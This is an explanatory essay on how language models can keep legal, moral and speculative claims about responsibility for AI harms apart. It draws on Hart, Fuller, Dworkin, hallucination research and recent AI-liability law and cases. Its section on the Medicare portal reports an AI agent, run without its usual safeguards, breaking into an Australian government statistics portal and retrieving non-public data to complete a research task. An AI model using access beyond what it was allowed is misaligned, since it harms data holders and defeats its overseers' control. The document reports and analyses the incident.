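# How language models separate law, ethics and speculation when they discuss responsibility

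## Legal, moral and speculative claims about responsibility

People ask language models who is responsible for harms such as a car crash, a botched repair or a bad investment. The answers may contain legal, moral or speculative claims. A legal claim states what the law of a named place provides at a named time. A moral claim states what is right, fair or blameworthy, whatever the law says. A speculative claim is about something still unsettled, such as a future ruling or statute, or a technology nobody has built.

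People need legal, moral and speculative claims for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to sue needs to know the law where they live, and needs a forecast if that law is unclear. Someone deciding whether to keep dealing with a company may care more about whether it behaved decently. Presenting one kind of claim as another is a category error, and it can mislead either person even when the facts in the answer are right.

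### One answer, sentence by sentence

Suppose a customer asks, "Who is responsible if a chatbot's advice costs me money?" and gets this reply: "A business is liable when it carelessly gives customers false information. The company invited you to trust its chatbot, so it would be unfair to leave you with the loss. Courts will treat the chatbot's words as the company's own. The company is responsible."

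The sentence about careless businesses is a legal claim, but an incomplete one because it gives no place or date. A statute, regulation or binding court decision would make it true if it applied in that country or state on that day. Good evidence would name the source of law, the place and the date, and include a check that the rule has not since been repealed or replaced. Without those details the sentence is too vague to check, since it might be accurate in one country but hold only for customers with a contract in another. "Liable" is also vague. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, repair it or be punished for it, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, lists financial compensation, a legal order and punishment as separate possibilities. The type of liability matters to a customer who wants a refund, because a regulator's power to fine the company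 is of little help to them.

The sentence about unfairness is supported by the reason that the company invited trust, and by a principle that makes this reason relevant, for instance that whoever invites reliance should answer for what follows. No statute could make the sentence true. A critic could reject the principle, or accept it and point to a notice on the screen telling customers to check the advice before acting. Facts matter to this argument but do not settle it on their own.

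The sentence about courts is speculative because its truth depends on rulings that no judge has yet made. Until judges rule, it should be stated as a probability with reasons, such as "perhaps a 70% chance, because courts in this country already hold firms to their recorded phone messages, though no appeal court has considered a chatbot." (The number and the reasons are invented too.) A single forecast is hard to grade, because a good 70% forecast still fails 30% of the time. Over many forecasts, a reader can check calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the forecasts prove true. Probabilities also suit some statements about present law, because when the existing sources conflict, a flat statement of the law is partly a guess about how a court would read them.

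The remaining sentence, "The company is responsible", could summarize any or all of the others, and its wording doesn't show which. Much of this ambiguity comes from the word "responsible".

### Four senses of "responsible"

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" and illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a post or an agreed task. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He blamed the winter storms, which can also be responsible in this sense. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions despite rumours that he was insane. Hart called this capacity-responsibility,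 which consists in having powers such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and, in civil proceedings, responsible for the loss of life and property. This is the legal form of liability-responsibility. Hart also recognised a moral form, in which the captain is responsible for the deaths.

Hart's senses of responsibility do not correspond exactly to legal, moral and speculative claims. The claim that a man's drinking sank a ship is primarily factual. A role can bring several kinds of duty, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. People also use "moral responsibility" both for an obligation to do something and for being accountable for something already done, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*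 entry points out. So a company can have a moral responsibility to warn its customers without being morally responsible for a particular customer's loss.

Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, shows how easily the word "responsible" shifts between meanings. A guest at a party knocks over an expensive vase, and the host angrily asks who is responsible. The guest plainly caused the breakage, but the host probably also wants to know who is to blame and perhaps who should pay. A malicious shove would justify a claim for compensation and a good deal of resentment, while a stumble might justify neither, even though the guest caused the breakage in both cases.

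A reply about harm from a chatbot can slide from cause to liability to duty while using the same word. "The chatbot's false figure was responsible for your loss" reports a cause. "So the company that runs it is responsible for your loss" sounds like a restatement, but it reads as a claim of liability. "So the company is responsible for putting things right" states a duty. Each step needs a premise that the reply leaves out. The first is that the company is answerable for what its software produces, and the second is that law or fairness requires repayment rather than, say, an apology. Hart observed that when we speak of a living person, "was responsible for" an outcome usually indicates cause and "is responsible for" it indicates liability. The same seems to hold for companies that are still trading, though a hurried reader is unlikely to notice the tense.

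The causal premise is also weaker than it sounds, because causal responsibility alone cannot determine who should pay. Porter and colleagues count as a cause anything that is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. In the chatbot case, such a set might contain the false figure, the company's decision to publish the chatbot, the customer's decision to act without checking, and a fall in the market. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not produce the loss, so all of them are causes, including the customer's own decision.

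Someone who did not cause a harm can still be responsible for it. Lawyers and philosophers generally treat causal responsibility as necessary for liability, but *What's my role?* notes an exception in vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for another's act without having contributed to the harm, as an employer may for an employee. A denial of capacity can mislead in a similar way. "The chatbot does not understand finance, so it is not responsible" may be right about the chatbot. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can be causes and have tasks but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, partly because no legal system treats them as legal persons. But the chatbot's lack of responsibility does not show whether the company is liable.

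Scholars make this mistake too. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, observes that before Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote on the subject, writers on law and morals often used the word in different senses from one another, and even switched senses within their own arguments, so implausible claims went unchallenged. He also thinks Hart's scheme puts too much emphasis on blame. Gardner sees the basic kind of responsibility as the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, and he thinks people often ask who is responsible because they want that explanation. His criticism has some force here, because a customer may want to know why the chatbot gave a false figure before wanting anyone to pay.

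Other lists of the senses of "responsibility" are longer than Hart's, which has four. Feinberg found ten or eleven senses, and Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts, which she offers as a way to find out what the parties to a dispute disagree about. Hart's four are enough to show that "the company is responsible" can express several different claims.

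### Five category errors

The examples below are invented, and each concerns the same customer and the same loss.

1. A proposal stated as law. The customer reads that "under the Automated Advice Act, chatbot companies must refund losses like yours". The Act is a bill, and no chamber has voted on it.

2. Old or foreign law stated as current local law. "You have six years to bring a claim" was accurate until the legislature cut the period to three, or is accurate only across the border. The sentence is still a legal claim, but it has the wrong date or the wrong place attached. A customer who relies on it and waits four years loses the case before it starts.

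3. A moral verdict stated as a legal one. "The company is liable because it took advantage of your trust." Perhaps it did take advantage. Unless some rule of law makes that a ground for liability, the sentence has attached a moral reason to a legal conclusion.

4. Legality taken to settle morality. "The terms of service exclude liability and the law permits such terms, so the company did nothing wrong." The customer may have no case and still have a fair complaint. David Hume's old warning about moving from "is" to "ought" applies to that "so".

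5. A forecast stated as settled. "Companies answer in court for what their chatbots tell customers," when no court in the customer's country has ruled on the point and the real support is an expectation that one will.

Careful people can also mix present law with forecasts. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises in a discussion of military AI, frames legal responsibility as the question "Who is, or will be, liable for this?" A victim could sensibly ask this, but answering it takes two kinds of evidence, because statutes can support a claim about who is liable now and only a reasoned forecast can support one about who will be liable later.

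A category error differs from a hallucination, which is a fluent statement from a model that is false or has no source, such as an invented court case. The bill in the example exists. It may pass, and the forecast about courts may come true, but neither would have justified telling the customer that the matter was already law. The errors also need different checks. An official register of legislation will show that the bill is not yet law and that the time limit is outdated. Looking things up helps much less with "the law permits such terms, so the company did nothing wrong", because the statement about the law may be accurate and the mistake is in the inference.

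### How a model produces an answer

Language models are first pretrained on a huge body of text, typically by learning to predict the next word. That text can include statutes and judgments, newspaper columns, law-firm newsletters about pending bills, and forum arguments about who should pay for what. Predicting the next word does not require labels showing whether a sentence reports a law, a grievance or a guess, and all three often use the same phrase, "is responsible".

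Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use while it answers. These documents can include the current text of a statute, but also a blog post about a bill.

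*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models make confident errors and why those errors persist. The proof treats a text generator as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If that classifier cannot separate valid statements from errors, the generator will also produce errors. Where plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, the generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's. The problem is worst for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The date an obscure regulation took effect seems to be the same sort of fact. The proof applies less well to moral claims, because it assumes an agreed line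 between valid statements and errors.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting doubt. Human ratings also discourage admitting doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model, a program that learns from those ratings and then scores the assistant's output during training, picks up this preference.

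*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured the change by comparing three models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On a test of academic and professional subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence rose from 48.2 to 91.8 per cent, while its accuracy rose only from 64.1 to 68.4 per cent. On grade-school science questions, however, the increase brought confidence closer to accuracy, because the untuned model had been underconfident. Its stated confidence rose from 49.2 to 90.4 per cent while its accuracy stayed at 82.2 per cent. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a large commercial chatbot.

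Hedging words such as "likely" or "perhaps" might help readers tell established claims from speculative ones if a model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then calculated the level of confidence that went with each hedging word. Estimating GPT-5's confidence from its hedging words gave an average error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence barely differed from one hedging word to another. If the meaning of these words also varies within a single reply, "likely" may express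 one degree of confidence in a sentence about the law and another in a sentence about future rulings.

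## A worked case: who answers for harm caused by an AI system

Judges and lawmakers in several places have begun to answer the invented customer's question about a chatbot's costly advice. Their answers differ, and some are very recent, so every statement of current law below describes the law as of 4 December 2026.

### The law in British Columbia, the European Union and California

The closest real case comes from British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back, applied in time, and then learned that the airline refused applications made after travel. That rule was on another page of the website.

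In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove that the other side owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and that it was careless in failing to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. This supports the legal finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, though it could be read as a remark about fairness.

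Air Canada also argued, without giving reasons, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

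The decision is good evidence of how one tribunal applied existing negligence law to a chatbot in February 2024, but weaker evidence of a general rule. The tribunal hears small claims, and Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because the airline never produced them. Another company might produce its terms and win. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of law academics, called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. An article in Business Law Today acknowledges that the tribunal is not a court but concludes that companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools, which is a broader lesson than one award to one customer can support.

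The European Union has approached the question through product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The EU's 1985 directive on the subject left doubt about what counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it and includes software in the definition. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software includes AI systems, even those that customers reach through the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers.

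A model could easily get the directive's date wrong, because it entered into force in December 2024 but covers only products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive continued only for products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed that gap by changing the date to 8 December. The old directive still governs earlier products, so for some years a correct answer will depend on when the product reached the market. That date is harder to determine for software, because a company may update a chatbot every few weeks, and no court has yet had to decide when an update brings an older service under the new rules.

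The new rules would not help the customer recover a financial loss anyway. They cover death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person does not use for work. Losing money without any of that damage, known as pure economic loss, does not by itself trigger liability. The customer would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the directive does not change. In the claim "Software is a product under the new EU directive, so the company must repay you", the first part is accurate, but the directive does not support the conclusion.

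Liability is harder to settle when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user takes it and is injured. The European Union states in the directive's recitals that information is not a product, but also that a company which builds a product capable of behaving unexpectedly should still answer for the resulting harm. A lawyer could describe the recommendation as information or as the behaviour of defective software. The directive covers no products yet, so no court can have ruled on this under it, and a confident answer either way is a forecast of how courts will rule.

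California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available to people sued for developing, modifying or using an AI that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still use other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The boundary between the banned and permitted defences is unclear, because a defendant can apparently still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Judges will have to decide how far that argument can go.

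The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) also creates no new ground for suing. A claimant still needs one, such as the general rule, cited in the bill's legislative analysis, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A model's answer that "the company is liable under AB 316" is therefore wrong, because the bill removes a defence but does not establish liability.

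None of these laws makes the AI system itself liable. Only a legal person, which can be a human being or a company, can owe damages, and no country is known to treat an AI system as one. At least three American states have passed statutes against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it in 2024. These statutes rule out the AI as a defendant, but they do not determine who is liable among the developer, the company that deployed the system and the person who used it.

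### Proposals and early rulings that people mistake for law

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on the same day as the product liability reform. The AI directive would have helped people who sue over someone's fault by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year.

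Years of commentary on the withdrawn proposal are still online, and the two directives have similar names. A mix-up is hard to spot because the surviving directive also contains presumptions. Under the new product liability rules, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Unless an answer names the directive, a reader can't tell whether "EU law may presume that the AI caused your harm" is a fair summary of the new rules or a description of the withdrawn proposal.

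Proposals about AI personhood can be mistaken for law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The Commission never proposed such a law, but the phrase still circulates. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, was drafted to declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. Anyone who finds the bill's text has to check whether it passed before citing it as Ohio law, because the text doesn't include that information.

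A court ruling can decide less than people think. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway allowed product liability claims over the app's design, and declined at that point to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and no jury decided whether the company had caused the death. It is therefore false to say that a court held Character.AI liable, and an exaggeration to say that a court held that chatbots are products.

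Specialists can also get a date wrong when the law changes. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *LAAF*, a review of accountability for language models, that the duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. That was the original date, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The responsibility gap

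Whether anyone deserves blame for what an AI system does is a moral question, and some philosophers have argued that sometimes nobody does. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, starts from the idea that people can fairly blame a machine's maker or operator only when that person can predict and control what the machine does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that nobody programmed or could predict. Blaming the maker then seems unfair, and the machine itself cannot bear blame, so there is nobody to hold responsible.

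In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commanding officer sent it into battle but could not control which target it chose. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

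Both arguments assume that fair blame requires control over the particular act, or at least the ability to predict it. The main reply is that it requires less. Someone who lets a badly trained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but knows that it may bite one and is to blame if it does. Similarly, a company that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable has chosen to put other people at risk. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, challenges the assumption directly by arguing that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm.

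The reply is persuasive when the kind of harm was foreseeable. That probably covers most chatbot cases, since companies know that chatbots make false statements. The reply is less persuasive when a company has tested a system thoroughly and it still does something nobody had imagined. Defenders of the reply can call that an accident, like a well-maintained tyre bursting. Someone who favours Matthias's view will answer that a tyre does not choose what to do, and that victims reasonably want someone to answer for harm that looks so much like the result of a decision.

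Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases his version of the gap on causes. He uses Promise Theory, a framework in which each part of a system is responsible for its own choice to accept what another part sends it. An AI agent may combine a model from one company with software tools from several others, and Burgess argues that there may be no traceable causal link between its decision and any particular human. His gap is narrower than Matthias's because he still gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility and allows that negligent policies could shift the blame. Because his rule makes a tool responsible for granting an agent's request, it oddly seems to imply that a website an agent broke into shares responsibility for letting it in. That may be a fair description of the causes, but it is a poor guide to blame. Despite the paper's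 title, Burgess argues from a theory of how systems work and not from the law of any place, so his paper is not a good source for what the law provides.

Settling the dispute about the gap would not settle who is legally liable. If Matthias and Sparrow are right that nobody is to blame when a learning system injures someone, a court applying the new EU rules could still order the manufacturer to pay, because product liability does not depend on blame. If the critics are right and the company is plainly to blame for a customer's financial loss, the customer still has no claim under the directive, which does not cover that kind of loss. California's legislators could ban the autonomy defence without taking a position on the gap, because there are other reasons to make companies pay, such as their ability to insure against the cost or the incentive it gives them to be more careful.

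### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows how quickly legal, moral and speculative claims mix while events are still unfolding. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model with tools that let it act on websites and other software, broke into a government website. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament establish the outline of what happened, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in a timeline. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

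This happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Some reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days later.

The record is less clear about what the agent took. In its email OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Edison (2026), in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, includes credentials in a list of what it retrieved. The email is the more direct source, but it is also a company's account of its own conduct, so a careful answer would attribute the statement to OpenAI. One fact makes a leak of patient records less likely: the portal holds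 aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*

No court has decided whether the access broke Australian law, but *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, states that the agent got in "without breaking any current law". It also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not show that there was no offence.

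The federal Criminal Code already makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI has called the incident unintentional, according to Jose's Reuters article *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A court would have to decide whose intention counts when an employee gives an AI agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into a system to complete it. The responsibility gap argument raises a similar question about blame, but a court would answer the legal question by interpreting the Code's rules on companies, and could convict or acquit without deciding who deserves blame.

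The headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) is ambiguous. "Should be charged" might mean that the evidence meets the legal test for a prosecution, or that the company deserves to be prosecuted. Someone could believe the company deserves it but that the evidence falls short, perhaps because the prosecution could never prove intent.

Proposals for new law have caused even more confusion. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the incident and told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also recommended that officials consider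 options for criminal law reform. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one option is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct after the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, however, states that Australia "will create criminal penalties".

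As of 4 December 2026, none of this was law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Edison, the government has not yet defined how much a company would have to know, or how careless it would have to be, to commit an offence.

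Forecasts about the bill should treat its stages separately. The prime minister has publicly promised a bill, so it seems likely to be introduced in 2027. A new offence is less certain, because the government has committed only to considering one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a bill in 2027 is 90%, the chance that such a bill contains the offence is 60%, and the chance that parliament then passes it in that form is 80%. The chance of all three is about 43%, so the forecast "Australia will make this a crime" would be more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step is more likely than not.

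Even if parliament creates the offence, it would ordinarily apply only to conduct after the law takes effect. Both Head Topics articles predict that OpenAI will face no consequences for the June incident. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about what police, prosecutors and ministers will do, and a model should not present it as a finding that the company did nothing unlawful.

### A model answer

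Suppose someone asks an assistant, "A company's AI system caused me a loss. Is the company responsible?" An answer of about 150 words could keep the legal, moral and speculative claims apart like this:

> It depends on where you live and what you lost. This is the law as of 4 December 2026. In British Columbia, a small-claims tribunal made an airline compensate a customer in 2024 for its chatbot's careless misinformation, but courts need not follow that decision. In California, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, though you must still prove your claim. In the European Union, new product liability rules will cover injury, property damage and lost data caused by software released after 8 December, but not financial loss alone. Morally, a company that releases a system it knows is unpredictable should make good any harm it could have foreseen, even if the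 law doesn't require it, though some philosophers disagree. Looking ahead, Australia will probably introduce an AI safety bill in 2027, because its prime minister has promised one, but the bill is unlikely to cover past losses. Which country or state are you in?

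## Philosophical arguments on whether law can be separated from morality and prediction

Anyone who sorts an answer into legal, moral and speculative claims assumes that the three can be separated. Legal philosophers have long disputed whether a person can say what the law is without judging what is right, and whether a statement of law is anything more than a forecast of what courts will do.

### Hume and the missing premise

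One of the invented replies to the customer is that the law permits the company's terms of service, "so the company did nothing wrong". Hume described the problem with arguments like this in Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs using "is", then suddenly switch to "ought". He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer should explain how it can follow from statements of an entirely different kind.

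Someone could agree that the law permits the company's terms and still believe, without contradiction, that the company did something wrong. Concluding that the company did nothing wrong requires another premise, such as "whatever the law permits is morally acceptable". Few people would accept that premise once it was stated, since the law lets people break most promises to their friends. "A company may hold customers to terms they had a fair chance to read" is more plausible, but then the argument also needs evidence about how the company displayed its terms.

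Legal facts can still matter to a moral argument. Australian law requires drivers to keep left, and a driver who keeps right there does something morally wrong, because other people rely on the rule. The moral premise, that people shouldn't needlessly endanger others, is so widely accepted that people rarely state it.

Hume also made the more ambitious claim that people feel moral distinctions and do not discover them by reason. He wrote that someone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, passions and actions, but no fact that is its wickedness, until they notice their own disapproval. Many philosophers reject this, and some think that a fact alone can show that an act is wrong, such as the fact that it was done purely to enjoy hurting someone. But their view does not commit them to saying that legality alone shows that an act is right.

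### Stating the law without approving of it

Legal positivism is the view that a rule counts as law because of social facts, such as who made it and how, whether or not it is a good rule. The English legal theorist John Austin wrote in 1832, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) defends a qualified version of this view, in which a rule does not stop being law because it is immoral or become law because it is desirable, unless the legal system itself provides otherwise. For example, the laws that gave masters rights over their slaves were evil, but a historian can say exactly what those rights were without approving of them.

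Hart credits the reformer Jeremy Bentham with spotting two opposite mistakes. An anarchist argues that because a rule ought not to be law, it is not law and he is free to ignore it. A reactionary argues that because a rule is law, it is what the law ought to be. A chatbot makes something like the anarchist's mistake when it states a moral verdict as a legal one, and something like the reactionary's when it treats the law as settling what is moral.

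Positivists still need some way to identify the law. Austin thought laws were general commands from a sovereign, backed by threats. Hart objected that this makes a legal system resemble a gunman demanding money from a very large number of people. Austin's account also leaves out rules about contracts and wills. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that these rules give people powers to arrange their own affairs. In Hart's account, a legal system rests on rules about how to make law that its officials accept. The invented Automated Advice Act is therefore not law, however fair its refunds would be, because no chamber has voted on it.

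The opposing tradition, natural law, holds that morality limits what can count as law. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that human laws are invalid if they conflict with the law of God. Austin replied that a court would hang anyone who raised this as a defence. That is good evidence of what courts do, but a natural lawyer can accept it and still deny that the court has any real authority to hang the defendant.

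Whether an immoral statute is still law became a practical question after the Second World War. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. In Hart's account, the court treated the Nazi statute as void because it offended the conscience of decent people. Hart would have preferred an openly retrospective law, which would have made it clear that punishing her meant sacrificing an important principle. He argued that anyone can understand the criticism that a law is too evil to obey, whereas claiming that it was never law starts a philosophical dispute.

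Hart relied on a misleading report of the case. In 1960 the legal scholar H. O. Pappe showed that the court had not declared the statute invalid, and Hart acknowledged the correction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His argument for candour doesn't depend on the case, but his original article is a poor source for what the court decided.

### Fuller on order and purpose

*Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) replied to Hart in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller imagined a king who forgets his own commands and so punishes people who obeyed them, and who later mumbles his orders so badly that nobody can follow them. In Fuller's view, this king has failed to make even bad law. Fuller concluded that law has an "internal morality", which includes clear rules and officials who follow them. Legal systems can have more or less of it, and he thought the Nazi regime had so little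 that some of its statutes did not deserve to be called law.

Hart had already pointed out that a regime could apply its rules with perfect impartiality and still keep a population enslaved. Fuller believed that consistency goes with goodness more readily than with evil, especially when judges must explain their decisions, though he admitted this might seem naive. The disagreement matters little for questions about British Columbia or California, where legislatures publish their statutes and courts broadly follow them.

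Fuller's argument about interpretation matters more in ordinary cases. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule has a core of settled meaning, which plainly covers a car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases such as bicycles and roller skates. In the penumbra a judge must choose, and a sensible judge will consider the rule's purpose. Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on purpose. His example was a working army truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule bans it.

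Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but the law seems to be aimed at the other man. Fuller concluded that a reader can't say what a rule is without considering what its drafters thought ought to be.

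These examples are persuasive evidence against the idea that a word's dictionary meaning settles the easy cases. They are weaker evidence that stating the law requires moral approval. Hart pointed out that "ought" can refer to any standard, and a poisoner whose victim survives may say he ought to have given her a second dose. A lawyer who thinks the station law is cruel can still see whom it targets. The lawyer's sympathies are harder to keep out when a rule has several purposes, because they may influence which purpose seems to be the main one.

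Judges can disagree about how to apply even a rule that sets an exact number. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a statute that allows 15 days for an appeal and a party who files on day 16 because their lawyer was in hospital. A formalist judge, who decides by the legal rule alone, would dismiss the appeal because the statute has no exception. Another judge might accept it, citing the purpose of the deadline and the principle of access to justice. So the answer to "Can I still appeal?" may depend on how judges in that country usually reason, which researchers can study. Koref and colleagues had legal experts label the arguments in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts, and the results challenge the common view that courts in the region are formalistic.

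### Dworkin on hard cases

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further than Fuller. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he rejected Hart's claim that judges in hard cases must make a choice that the law leaves open. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, reasoning that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Pomona College's teaching notes, *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, describe this as a moral principle outside the statute.

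Dworkin distinguished principles of this kind from rules. A rule applies completely or not at all, so if the law requires two witnesses to a will, a will with one witness is invalid. A principle has weight, and other considerations can outweigh it. The law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs, as when a trespasser occupies land for so long that he becomes its owner, but the principle that people should not profit from their wrongs is still part of the law.

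Dworkin next argues that judges treat such principles as binding. Lawyers would say that a judge who ignored a relevant principle had made a legal mistake. But many of these principles were never enacted by a legislature, so a test based only on how a rule was made will miss them. Judges have to work out which principles best justify the existing statutes and decisions, and Dworkin thought that this takes moral judgement. He later imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers who could justify an entire legal system this way. Real judges can justify only the parts that seem relevant to their case.

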